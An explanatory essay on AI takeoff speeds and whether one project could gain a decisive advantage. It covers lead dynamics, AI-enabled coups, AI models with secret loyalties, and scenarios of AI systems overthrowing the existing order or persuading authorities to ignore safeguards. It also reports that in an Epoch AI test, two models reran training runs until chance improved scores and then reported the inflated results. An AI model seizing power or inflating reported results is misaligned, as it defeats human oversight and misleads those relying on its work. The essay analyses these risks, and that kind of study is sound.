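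The species that takes off first is the one with the largest product of starting quantity and efficiency, so a newcomer can still win if it is efficient enough. The same is true of the two economies. To reach infinity at the same time as the leader, a follower has to grow faster at any given size by a factor of (*T* + *τ*)/*T*. If it is six months behind, it has to grow 6 per cent faster when *T* is 8 years, 50 per cent faster when *T* is 1 year and six times as fast when *T* is 0.1 years. Slightly better research or higher investment could therefore cancel the lead early in the takeoff, but almost nothing could do so later.

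All these ratios assume that the economies share nothing. Between *T* = 8 and *T* = 1, the output the leader adds each year rises 64-fold. If 90 per cent of the progress behind that growth had reached both economies at once, the leader's advantage would have shrunk from about 6 per cent to about 1 per cent instead of growing to 50 per cent, even with the same initial lead and takeoff speed.

The formula also applies more naturally to countries than to companies. A company with a hundred-thousandth of the world's income is far behind on the output curve, however good its AI is. To compare two AI companies, the curve would have to measure something that feeds back into a company's own progress, such as the quality of its AI software.

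### Is the ideas lead what matters?

One reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the ideas lead rather than the clock-time lead. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". The model assumed that a long enough clock-time lead was decisive, then shortened the lead required as progress sped up. He thought tying dominance directly to the ideas lead would be better. He wrote that it would be a "super cool confirmation" if historical data showed that the number of years needed had fallen in step with the rise in ideas per year.

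If the lead in ideas is what matters, a shrinking lead in clock time does not in itself hurt the leader. A leader that makes a tenth of its own progress still goes from 100 private ideas to 126. But it needs 3,000 however fast progress is, so the 2019 argument still fails. Acceleration helps the leader only by letting it add private ideas more quickly.

Using a single threshold also assumes that ideas are interchangeable. Another commenter thought that each capability has its own easy discoveries, so progress on it is rapid when someone first pursues it seriously and then slows down. Different projects would pursue different capabilities, and one might gain an overwhelming advantage in a single important area without being far ahead in general. Kokotajlo partly agreed, but replied that if taking over the world requires many capabilities, these bursts of progress might average out, leaving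 several groups about equally able to do it. He wasn't sure, and thought the question was important to study.

A count of ideas can badly understate or overstate a leader's advantage. A follower may match the leader's total in five weeks and still lack the one discovery it needs. Or the leader may have thousands of private improvements that are of no use against an army.

### Secrets that leak at the old speed

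The correction assumes that public knowledge speeds up along with everything else. A commenter on the review raised Kokotajlo's 2019 point that leaks and spying may not speed up as much as AI research. If so, hoarding would be easier than in earlier accelerations.

Suppose the leader finds 10 of the world's 100 ideas each year and keeps each one secret for five years. It then has 50 private ideas, which puts it about six months ahead. If research speeds up tenfold and secrets still last five years, the leader eventually has 500 private ideas and is still six months ahead, while the lead it needs for a decisive strategic advantage has fallen from 30 years to three. If secrets lasted only six months at the new pace, it would have 50 private ideas and be less than three weeks ahead.

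Slow leaks can stop a lead from shrinking. But the leader would need five years to build up its 500 private ideas, and even that is only a sixth of the 3,000 it needs. One year after the speedup, it would have about 140 and be just under two months ahead. Kokotajlo still expected leaks to lag behind technology, but he did not know whether this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads. He was comfortable predicting only that a decisive strategic advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in the past.

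The disagreement continued in 2025, when a commenter disputed Forethought's view that preventing technology from spreading between countries would take a large, coordinated effort. Citing Kokotajlo's 2019 post, the commenter argued that even if China were progressing at 100 times the normal speed, its ideas would still reach the United States at an ordinary human pace.

A determined spy may be able to steal a project's work even at an ordinary pace. Rodriguez reports that security experts at major AI companies told Kokotajlo that the Chinese Communist Party had probably penetrated their companies already, and that "if they really wanted something, they could take it." The companies could protect themselves better, but stronger security would slow them down. A leader would lose some of its lead every month to guard against a single theft that could take everything it has hoarded.

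### How much of the argument survived

One reader thought Kokotajlo was being too hard on himself, because a soft takeoff could still produce a decisive strategic advantage and the correction only changed how long a lead had to last. Kokotajlo agreed that this was still possible, but he thought his argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion. The automatic shrinking of leads works more strongly against domination when progress is more widely distributed, and he considered wide distribution a large part of what makes a takeoff soft.

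He still thought that the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up, and that leads of a few months to a few years are fairly common. He also described how one company could get far ahead in a takeoff lasting several years. Progress might be so unevenly distributed that about 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research happened inside a single corporation. He thought that would probably be enough if it were true at the start of the takeoff.

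He gave no calculation, but the earlier numbers allow a rough test of his estimate. Suppose the company starts level with everyone else, keeps its discoveries private, and needs 3,000 of them. At ten times the old pace, the world finds 1,000 ideas a year and the company finds 300 of them, so it needs ten years. At a hundred times the old pace, the company finds 3,000 a year and needs only one year. At 30 times, it needs about three years, so his estimate is plausible if progress is at least that fast. The estimate also requires that nobody else finds the same ideas and that none of them leak. A company with 1 per cent of the research would need 30 years even at the highest speed.

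### How a company could capture a state

Kokotajlo said he was confused because his corrected model did not seem to fit his view of history. He thought that rapid takeovers had happened many times, that power had become increasingly concentrated, and that one man could have ruled the world in the twentieth century if events had gone somewhat differently. One possible explanation he suggested was that small groups often gain control of large ones.

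To capture a government, a company needs enough of an advantage over the people who could stop it, not a 30-year lead over the world. If it succeeds, it gains the use of the state's army and taxes. It could also have the government shut down its domestic competitors, so a lead of a few months would not have to survive a long race. Christiano had already accepted that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. He had therefore not ruled out this route to world domination, although the company would have to succeed twice, first against its own government and then against other countries.

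By 2021, Kokotajlo thought the most plausible disaster was a coalition of powerful AI systems overthrowing the existing order, which would not require any one company to be far ahead.

He had offered little detail on how a company could gain control of a government. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could do so with AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as military planning, persuasion and hacking. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse to obey. If AI replaced those people and was loyal only to the head of a government or company, that check would disappear. Some systems might have secret loyalties, appearing to serve the public while working for whoever had arranged their training. A few people might also have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's.

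Sole access to a new model is a kind of clock-time lead over the rest of society, including the government, rather than over a rival company. AI companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. The company decides when to release a model, so faster research does not automatically shorten that delay. If research produces 100 ideas a year, a three-month delay gives the company a lead of about 25 ideas, and at 1,000 ideas a year the lead is 250. Forethought warns that a delay of months could become an enormous gap in capability once AI progress accelerates, and thinks safety and security concerns may lengthen the delays. The shrinking of leads described in the 2021 correction therefore protects a government from a company much less than it protects one company from another.

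Rivals still matter because a government could use another company's AI to check what the leader was doing or to defend itself. Forethought thinks the risk of a coup is significantly higher if only one project is developing the most advanced AI, but still serious if several companies have similar systems. It cites past coups that succeeded with just a few battalions because the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. These are evidence that a small force can capture a state, but weaker evidence that it could take over the world, since other countries would have their own armies and perhaps their own advanced AI. Forethought expects a coup to lead to world domination only if AI has already given the country where it happens an extreme advantage over the others.

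*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a company building an automated army from scratch. It suggests that a company at the technological frontier could do this very quickly once robots can build more robots. Factories on that scale would be much harder to hide than a change to the company's software.

In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, members of Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimate the chance that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator, assuming that AIs do not take over themselves. Their guesses range from 2 to 20 per cent, and they think the probability is higher if small groups are included.

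The accompanying scenario assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they want, but that nobody can reliably check what its goals are. The team admits that these two assumptions are in tension, since a chief executive who cannot inspect an AI's goals cannot be sure that it is loyal to him. The scenario also requires an executive who wants that much power and a company with a commanding lead of three to six months over its American rivals. The AI Futures Project agrees that a takeover would be harder if several teams stayed close together. Shared progress would therefore still offer some protection, even though the company would be using its lead against its own government.

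Forethought's main remedy for exclusive access is to give powerful AI without delay to people who could resist a coup. Auditors, legislators from several parties and other trusted outsiders would get the same access as the company's executives and the head of state. Armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person could direct enough military AI to seize power. Forethought believes such measures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early enough. But it admits that a powerful leader might remove many of them while taking control, so it favours safeguards that one person cannot switch off.

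## The 2020–2021 dispute over measuring takeoff by world output

Safeguards against a coup take time to set up, and governments are more likely to hurry if they can see powerful AI coming. In a slow takeoff as Christiano defines it, they probably would, because weaker AI would already have doubled world output. The leader's rivals would also be much richer than before and have good AI of their own. But AI could also improve steadily inside a few laboratories while output stays near its usual path. A leading project would then face a world with today's wealth and weapons, and little alarm about AI.

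In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that output, usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP), is a poor guide to both the date and the speed of a takeoff. Yudkowsky reached a similar view in 2021 for different reasons, and Christiano disagreed with both of them.

### The point of no return

Kokotajlo cared about the date of the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Better AI would cause both this loss and faster economic growth, but the two might require different AI capabilities and take different lengths of time. He thought the point of no return could easily come years before or after growth picked up.

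The skills needed for politics or war might be easier to develop than those needed to speed up an entire economy, and they might be affordable sooner. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could direct a political faction, but it could not replace workers on a large scale until it was cheaper than they are. Testing new products, building factories and finding customers can also take longer than a war. An AI with bad goals might not have to seize power at first if it could persuade the authorities to ignore the people calling for stronger safeguards.

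One of his scenarios repeats the 2019 argument on a larger scale. In a cold war between superpowers, governments might keep most of the best AI research secret and off the market, so economic growth would stay ordinary. Most of the other scenarios are about people losing control to AI, which could happen even if several AIs were evenly matched. Those scenarios are reasons to distrust world output as a warning sign, but not reasons to expect a single winner.

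Kokotajlo considered the objection that AI has many more ways to be useful than to take over, so it should produce some extra growth before it can take over. He answered that faster growth might require AI to automate 30 per cent of human tasks, and that by then it might also be able to do everything some route to takeover requires. Simple arithmetic supports him. If machines did 30 per cent of all work instantly, output would rise by about 43 per cent. Four years of ordinary growth would bring the total increase to only about 60 per cent, so Christiano's four-year doubling would not yet have happened.

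He did not claim that any of this was conclusive. In a later comment on the LessWrong copy, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he stood by the post but reported that Christiano was still unconvinced. Christiano expected AI products to take much less time to develop than earlier products did, which would let companies deploy each system, and speed up the economy, in the months or years before a substantially better one existed.

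### Kokotajlo's alternative definition

Kokotajlo preferred to judge the speed of a takeoff by conditions before the point of no return. In his sense, a takeoff is slower if small failures give people a chance to learn, AI systems are varied, many people are worried, progress is spread across many projects, and the world is already changing in strange ways. These conditions are closer to what people want to know, but they make it harder to ask whether a slow takeoff could leave one project dominant. If a slow takeoff is partly one in which no project is far ahead, it can hardly produce a dominant project, whereas Christiano's criterion leaves that possibility open.

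Kokotajlo gave two scenarios in which his definition of takeoff speed and Christiano's give different results. In one, products take years to spread, and everyone is already alarmed by the time an AI can neutralise its opponents. World output grows by 3 per cent a year until well after that point, then by 300 per cent. This takeoff is slow by his definition and fast by Christiano's.

In the other scenario, a government takes over all the major computing centres in its country and works with a leading company to build a human-level AI. The AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, but at $10,000 per hour of thought it is too expensive to transform the economy, so world output still doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. Running a hundred copies day and night would cost about $9 billion a year. A large government could afford this, but very few employers would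 pay that much. This is a coherent case of one project dominating in what Christiano would call a slow takeoff, though it assumes that a government has already concentrated the computing power.

Kokotajlo agreed that the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better measure than output. It would also show which company was ahead in investors' view, but it would reveal nothing about a secret government project.

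### The conquistadors as a precedent

Kokotajlo argued that, at least once in history, the balance of power shifted before economic growth accelerated. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output was still roughly on the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not pick up much until about 1850. If a slow takeoff resembled this history at 10 to 100 times the speed, the 150-year gap would shrink to between 1.5 and 15 years.

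His main examples are three expeditions in the early sixteenth century. Besides Cortés in Mexico, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* covers Pizarro, who entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor at a meeting, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers. In several battles his enemies had more cannons, and neither plague nor civil war helped him. His case therefore answers the objection that the Europeans won mainly because of disease, although he wanted ports rather than whole empires.

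Kokotajlo argues that the Europeans succeeded because they had somewhat better technology and more experience of dealing with unfamiliar societies. They could judge which promises were safe to break and which local groups would join them. An AI might similarly need only a modest advantage in persuasion, hacking or piloting drones.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* (2020), Kokotajlo described conquest as largely a matter of convincing people to obey. A conqueror can start small, because each victory brings allies for the next battle. He said that native allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army. His argument is a good reply to the claim that a project must begin with more power than the rest of the world combined.

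The Spanish conquests are weaker evidence that a small advantage will usually be enough. The Spaniards were nearly destroyed several times, and Kokotajlo thought that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen other parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Cortés also relied on existing rivalries within Mexico. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor within months of arriving, but Spain did not control the whole region until 1572.

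The conquests also look more surprising when judged by world output than by national figures. Before industrialisation, population was a rough guide to output. By one set of estimates, Britain's population grew by 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39 per cent a year between 1500 and 1700. But growth in Spain, which made the largest conquests, rose only from 0.11 to 0.13 per cent, so even a careful observer of national growth could have missed the danger.

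The precedent fails most clearly as an example of a single winner. Spain, Portugal and other European states competed throughout, and the conquistadors fought one another. Europeans gained power over other continents, but no European state gained a decisive strategic advantage over the others. The closest parallel would be several AI companies or countries leaving everyone else behind while remaining rivals.

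### Slow adoption and a sudden end

In their 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed a different reason why output might give no warning. Yudkowsky thought that regulation and slow adoption already held back growth more than a lack of technology did. Rich countries could raise output by opening their borders and letting people build more houses, but they choose not to. Perfect AI translation would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place, since most of them are not about language. Useful AI could therefore exist for years with little effect on output, until some AI was capable enough to act without anyone's permission. In his example, a company has the technology to build a true self-driving car, but the world ends a few years before regulators would have approved it.

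*Lab vs. Life* describes a very different conclusion drawn from a similar premise. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society. So slow adoption leads to a sudden end only if an AI can become extremely powerful before people use it widely.

Christiano agreed that AI was slow to deploy in 2021. He expected powerful AI to be fast to deploy, and the systems in between to take an intermediate amount of time. AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, chips, mining equipment and power lines. Some places might refuse to build these things, but he thought the whole world was unlikely to refuse.

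He added that wide adoption need not involve many people. Google was already about 1 per cent of the American economy, and in his scenario Google and its peers would reach 10 to 20 per cent. That makes rapid growth more plausible but less protective, because much of the new wealth could go to a few companies.

Christiano also pointed to investment. He expected that, before the most powerful AI arrived, Google would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, chip production would expand enormously, and rising share prices would pay for still more research. Yudkowsky replied that the values of Tesla and Bitcoin had soared without much effect on housing or steel. A few hundred billion dollars a year is also less than 1 per cent of world output, so a boom could be obvious to investors but barely visible in growth figures. Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's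 if research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

Yudkowsky also doubted that heavy investment would prevent surprises. Important inventions often come from a neglected part of a well-funded field, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did. Someone might spend a billion dollars on the approach that leads to AGI before anyone else has spent a hundred million on it. This argument seems stronger than his argument about regulation, because it explains how one project could get ahead of rich and alert rivals.

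Self-driving cars, Yudkowsky's own example, are a partial test of the argument about regulation. *Self-driving car bets* describes both the technology and the rules as mature enough for deployment, but predicts that better technology would make deployment significantly faster. Regulators were therefore not the only obstacle.

### What each would bet on

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding bets because they expected much the same world until shortly before any catastrophe. Christiano thought it very likely that world output, then growing by 3 or 4 per cent a year, would grow by 10 per cent in some year before then. Yudkowsky thought 10 per cent would be hard to reach, and said that if AI clearly caused such growth, events would look much more like Christiano's forecast. He wanted the bet to exclude growth from a pandemic rebound. The bet was also flawed because Yudkowsky could win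 only when the world ended.

Christiano suggested that income from the coding model Codex would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two years.

Christiano also predicted that the chip designer Nvidia would lose ground to other companies exposed to AI, because competitors would erode what he called its tenfold markup. Yudkowsky made no prediction. Nvidia instead became the world's most valuable company in 2024. One firm's lead can evidently last for years in a well-funded, competitive industry.

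Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually bet on whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave this an 8 per cent chance and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that both companies reached that level in 2025. A commenter on the bet post thought that OpenAI's result did not yet meet the exact terms but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. The result is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since he had given it about twice Christiano's probability. However, the bet concerned how quickly AI gains abilities, not how quickly those abilities affect output.

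Christiano still put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three, and forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a similar estimate. Astral Codex Ten reported that the forecasters gave a 69 per cent chance that his four-year doubling would come first, about 4 points lower than before the debate.

### Short timelines

The sooner someone expects the most powerful AI, the harder it is for them to expect a four-year doubling of world output first. If AI causes a one-year doubling that begins in January 2030, the takeoff is slow only if a four-year doubling started by January 2026. For each of those four years in which output grows at the ordinary 3 per cent, it must grow faster in the remaining years to double in time.

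| Years of ordinary growth from 2026 | Growth needed in each remaining year before 2030 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 4 | Too late for a slow takeoff |

With growth still ordinary in 2026, the world economy would have to grow by about 25 per cent a year from 2027. Kokotajlo, who expected AGI soon, mostly concluded from this that a slow takeoff was unlikely, while Christiano mostly concluded that AGI was probably further away. He accepted that his forecast would have been wrong if AI had transformed the solar system as early as 2025.

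The two views are compatible if powerful AI takes several years to cause a one-year doubling of world output, as in Kokotajlo's scenario of the $10,000-an-hour AI. But then one project might gain control before the four-year doubling, which would come too late to enrich or alert its rivals.

### Continuous progress and a fast takeoff

Smooth growth in a rapidly expanding AI sector can produce a fast takeoff by Christiano's criterion, and so can slow adoption. Suppose AI improves steadily, but companies need five years to put each new system to use. If the fourth year's system can build and run factories without waiting for anyone, output stays near its trend for four years and then may double within a year.

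Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. In the discussion of the debate, one reader noted that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a test of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have told from the trend at what score a model would become useful. Christiano said he was happy to predict gradual change in jobs or revenue instead of test scores.

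Growth statistics can also hide rapid progress, because they weight each product's growth by its share of spending. Suppose AI services make up 2 per cent of spending, and each year their quantity doubles and their price halves. Their share stays at 2 per cent. If everything else grows by 3 per cent a year, total output grows by only about 5 per cent, however large the quantity of AI services becomes.

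A commenter discussing *Heretical Thoughts on AI* argued that weak economic effects should make people expect a slow takeoff without economic consequences rather than a sudden jump in ability. That could be the best situation for a leading project. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow* (2023), Cotra and Piper argue that a laboratory whose AI could replace all its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold, and might develop vastly superhuman systems in less than a year. Each system might be only slightly better than the last, but the rest of the economy would have almost no time to use any of them.

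## Models of takeoff driven by automated AI research, 2023–2026

In a takeoff like the one Cotra and Piper describe, the important feedback happens inside one laboratory, so forecasters increasingly asked how much AI speeds up AI research and development. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, reports in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that in some economic models, AI agents doing this work could compress many years of progress into months.

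This shift weakens one of Christiano's objections to Kokotajlo. Christiano thought a small project would need to trade with the rest of the world to keep growing, but a company whose AIs do its research gains researchers whenever its software improves, even if it buys no more chips.

### Davidson's 2023 model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy still simulated the whole economy, but it measured takeoff by what AI could do. Takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of the economy's mental tasks, weighted by their value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that replacing people would be profitable and that organisations could do it within a year if they made it a priority. The definition therefore allows for useful AI that people are slow to adopt.

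He admitted that 20 per cent was a fairly arbitrary starting point. A single success such as automated driving might account for 5 per cent, and at 50 per cent AI might already be transforming the world. World output was then about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it paid for human labour, so automating 20 per cent of that labour would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

The model turns the step from 20 to 100 per cent into a distance, measured in effective compute:

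effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

Halving the computation an algorithm needs raises effective compute as much as doubling the number of chips. Davidson's best guess was that training an AI to do all the tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one to do 20 per cent of them, but he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

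He then estimated how fast developers would cover that distance. With human investment alone, effective compute would roughly triple each year, and takeoff would last about 8 years. Modeling investment and its bottlenecks more carefully lengthened this to about 12 years. When he let AI do part of the research and raise output, which pays for more training, the estimate fell to about 5 years. He ran the model many times with different plausible inputs, and the median takeoff was about 3 years. Takeoff lasted less than about ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than 12 years in another tenth. He expected the further step to superintelligence to take less than a year.

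A three-year takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition, so a lead of a few months to a few years could leave either one project or several in the race. Davidson's model follows the world's largest training run, not competing companies. But many of its fastest takeoffs happen because developers quickly put a larger share of the world's AI chips into a single run, which leaves room for fewer runs of that size. The world has enough chips for a hundred runs at once if each uses 1 per cent of them, but only four if each uses 25 per cent.

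The model leaves out delays between developing and deploying an AI, and it assumes that abilities improve smoothly with research effort. It also cannot predict when an AI would become superhuman at persuasion or deception. These skills might matter more for taking power than the share of tasks the AI can do.

### The software intelligence explosion

In Davidson's model, better chips, more spending and better software all drive takeoff. In a software intelligence explosion, better software alone would be enough. AI systems improve AI software, which lets the same chips do the work of more researchers, and this added research improves the software faster. The process doesn't require new factories, so most of it could happen without outsiders seeing it.

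Whether AI progress speeds up or slows down once research is automated depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. In the equation for AI research given earlier, *r* equals *λ*/*β*. Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling efficiency also doubles the rate of research. Each doubling then takes less time than the last if *r* is greater than 1, and more time if *r* is less than 1.

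When extra AI researchers do not duplicate one another's work, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes four months.

| Return (*r*) | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for all five, a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 21 years | 33 years |
| 1 | 4 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 2.5 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 1 month | 11 months |
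| 3.6 | 16 days | 9 months |

In 2025 Davidson, by then working with Forethought, put *r* at about 1.2 but considered anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible, a range that includes both an explosion and a quick fizzle. Over the first few doublings, though, the length of the first doubling matters more than whether *r* is slightly above or below 1. If the first doubling takes four months, five doublings take 20 months when *r* is 1 and 16 months when it is 1.2.

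The main objection is that AI research also needs experiments. Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips, and better code does not produce more chips. Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally, so that doubling only the thinking raises research effort by a factor of about 1.4. Then an explosion requires *r* above 2, so an *r* of 1.2 is not enough.

However, better software also reduces the compute many experiments need, and a better researcher wastes fewer experiments. If each doubling of efficiency let a company run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, the threshold would return to 1. It would probably be between 1 and 2, since some experiments have to be as large as the systems they are meant to improve.

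### The AI Futures Project's model

*AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with colleagues, depicts this kind of takeoff at one fictional company. Co-author Eli Lifland summarised the plot in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). In early 2026, AI speeds up software progress to 1.5 times the rate people would achieve alone. During 2027, the company's AIs go from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. Robots that build more robots follow in 2028. The leader's rivals therefore don't get a long economic boom before the decisive stage.

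At the end of 2025, the team published a new forecasting model with three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. This stage ends with an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the second, AI automates research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Better taste helps offset the shortage of chips because the AI learns more from each experiment. The third stage is the intelligence explosion.

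The model's forecast date for the Automated Coder was first based on METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, thought this method had huge weaknesses. Nobody knew what task length would correspond to replacing a company's engineers, or whether any finite length would. They came to prefer coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. They estimate how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles, so that a rise in uplift from 1.5 to 2 counts as one doubling, and extend the trend.

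Their forecasts have moved a lot. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team started writing the scenario and somewhat later when they published it. After the new model came out, he expected the Automated Coder in late 2029, but this had moved to mid-2028 by the time of the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, takeoff would occur between late 2027 and mid-2029. A preliminary update in July raised the estimated pace to 75 per cent.

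The forecasts changed much more sharply in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their most important new evidence was METR's investigation of a single company.

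### How much AI already speeds up research

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, by examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models, as Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

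METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before. Its score, which combines the results of many tests, had been rising by about 15 points a year and was now rising by about 29, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Since 80 per cent of 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model, Kokotajlo's, had implied less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November.

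The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but outsiders cannot check its reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

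Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It is hoarding information much as Kokotajlo described in 2019, while also selling its AI to the public. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only if one counts models that Anthropic has not released. From public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump and otherwise no change in pace. A rival or government that watched only public releases could therefore miss a leader pulling ahead.

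Anthropic sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, with the speedup plausibly due to AI automating research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks the company has already crossed this threshold. She works at METR but had not seen Anthropic's unredacted Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

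The AI Futures Project used several methods to estimate from these findings when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending the trend in how much Anthropic's staff say AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Extending Anthropic's own figures on automated research tasks gives late 2027. Keeping only the runs of the AI Futures model that match the 1.7-fold acceleration gives a median of February 2027. This last method is the least convincing because that acceleration was very unlikely under the model, so few runs matched it. The team could not reach strong conclusions about why the model had been wrong. Several of the methods use data from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

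Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. But such figures describe how work is divided between people and AI, so they don't show how much slower Anthropic would be without Claude.

Counts of code can overstate how much AI speeds up research. In a July note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa considered what an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output would mean for its researchers' productivity. If they spent half their time coding before AI, a standard economic formula implies they became √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. If AI helps more with unimportant code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa warned that AI might also write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same job. If it writes exactly twice as much, the real rise in output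 is fourfold and the formula gives 2. Others at METR disagreed with his modelling. Doubling researchers' productivity would not double the pace of AI progress, since much of that progress comes from more computing power.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested something closer to research taste. Their organisation, Epoch AI, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training technique, with 3,000 hours of chip time each. Epoch compared the results with a recent method invented by humans, which neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's technique achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, or 35 per cent on a generous measure that ignores how much the technique slowed training. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

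Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them better scores, then reported the inflated results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People would have to check all such research carefully, which would offset some of the time saved by automating it.

Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still could not fully match it. Owen and Bye concluded that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks. Their colleague Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models performed Epoch's own work tasks to the standard it sets for an employee.

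These results are compatible with METR's. An AI that cannot invent a good method by itself can still make human researchers much faster by writing code and running experiments. But the forecasts for 2027 require AI to learn to invent good methods by itself soon, and Epoch's test is the most direct evidence that it had not done so by October 2026. The test covers only one research problem, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such skills are becoming harder to measure.

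Companies may not all be speeding up equally. METR investigated only Anthropic, and it gets a lower figure when it includes other companies' models, which weakly suggests that those companies have sped up less. If Anthropic was progressing 1.7 times as fast because of AI and a competitor was getting no such help, Anthropic would gain about eight months of ordinary progress on that competitor each year.

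### What a six-month lead becomes

Suppose one company automates its research six months before its closest rival, and its research then runs ten times as fast. When the rival automates its own research, the leader is still six months ahead in clock time, but its ideas lead has grown tenfold, to five years of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo's 2021 correction does little to reduce this advantage, because it applies to progress that companies share, and here the leader makes nearly all of its progress itself.

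Five years is a long time in AI, enough to separate the Codex model of 2021 from the coding tools of late 2026. But a five-year lead in software would not by itself provide weapons or factories, and it is much less than the 30 years in Kokotajlo's 2019 argument.

The leader is also unlikely to jump to ten times the ordinary pace overnight. If it ran at twice the ordinary pace for two months, four times for the next two and eight times for the last two, it would make 2.3 years of ordinary progress in six months. At METR's 1.7-fold speedup, it would make only about ten months of progress in the same time. Whether a small lead becomes a large one therefore depends on how much AI speeds up research before the second company catches on.

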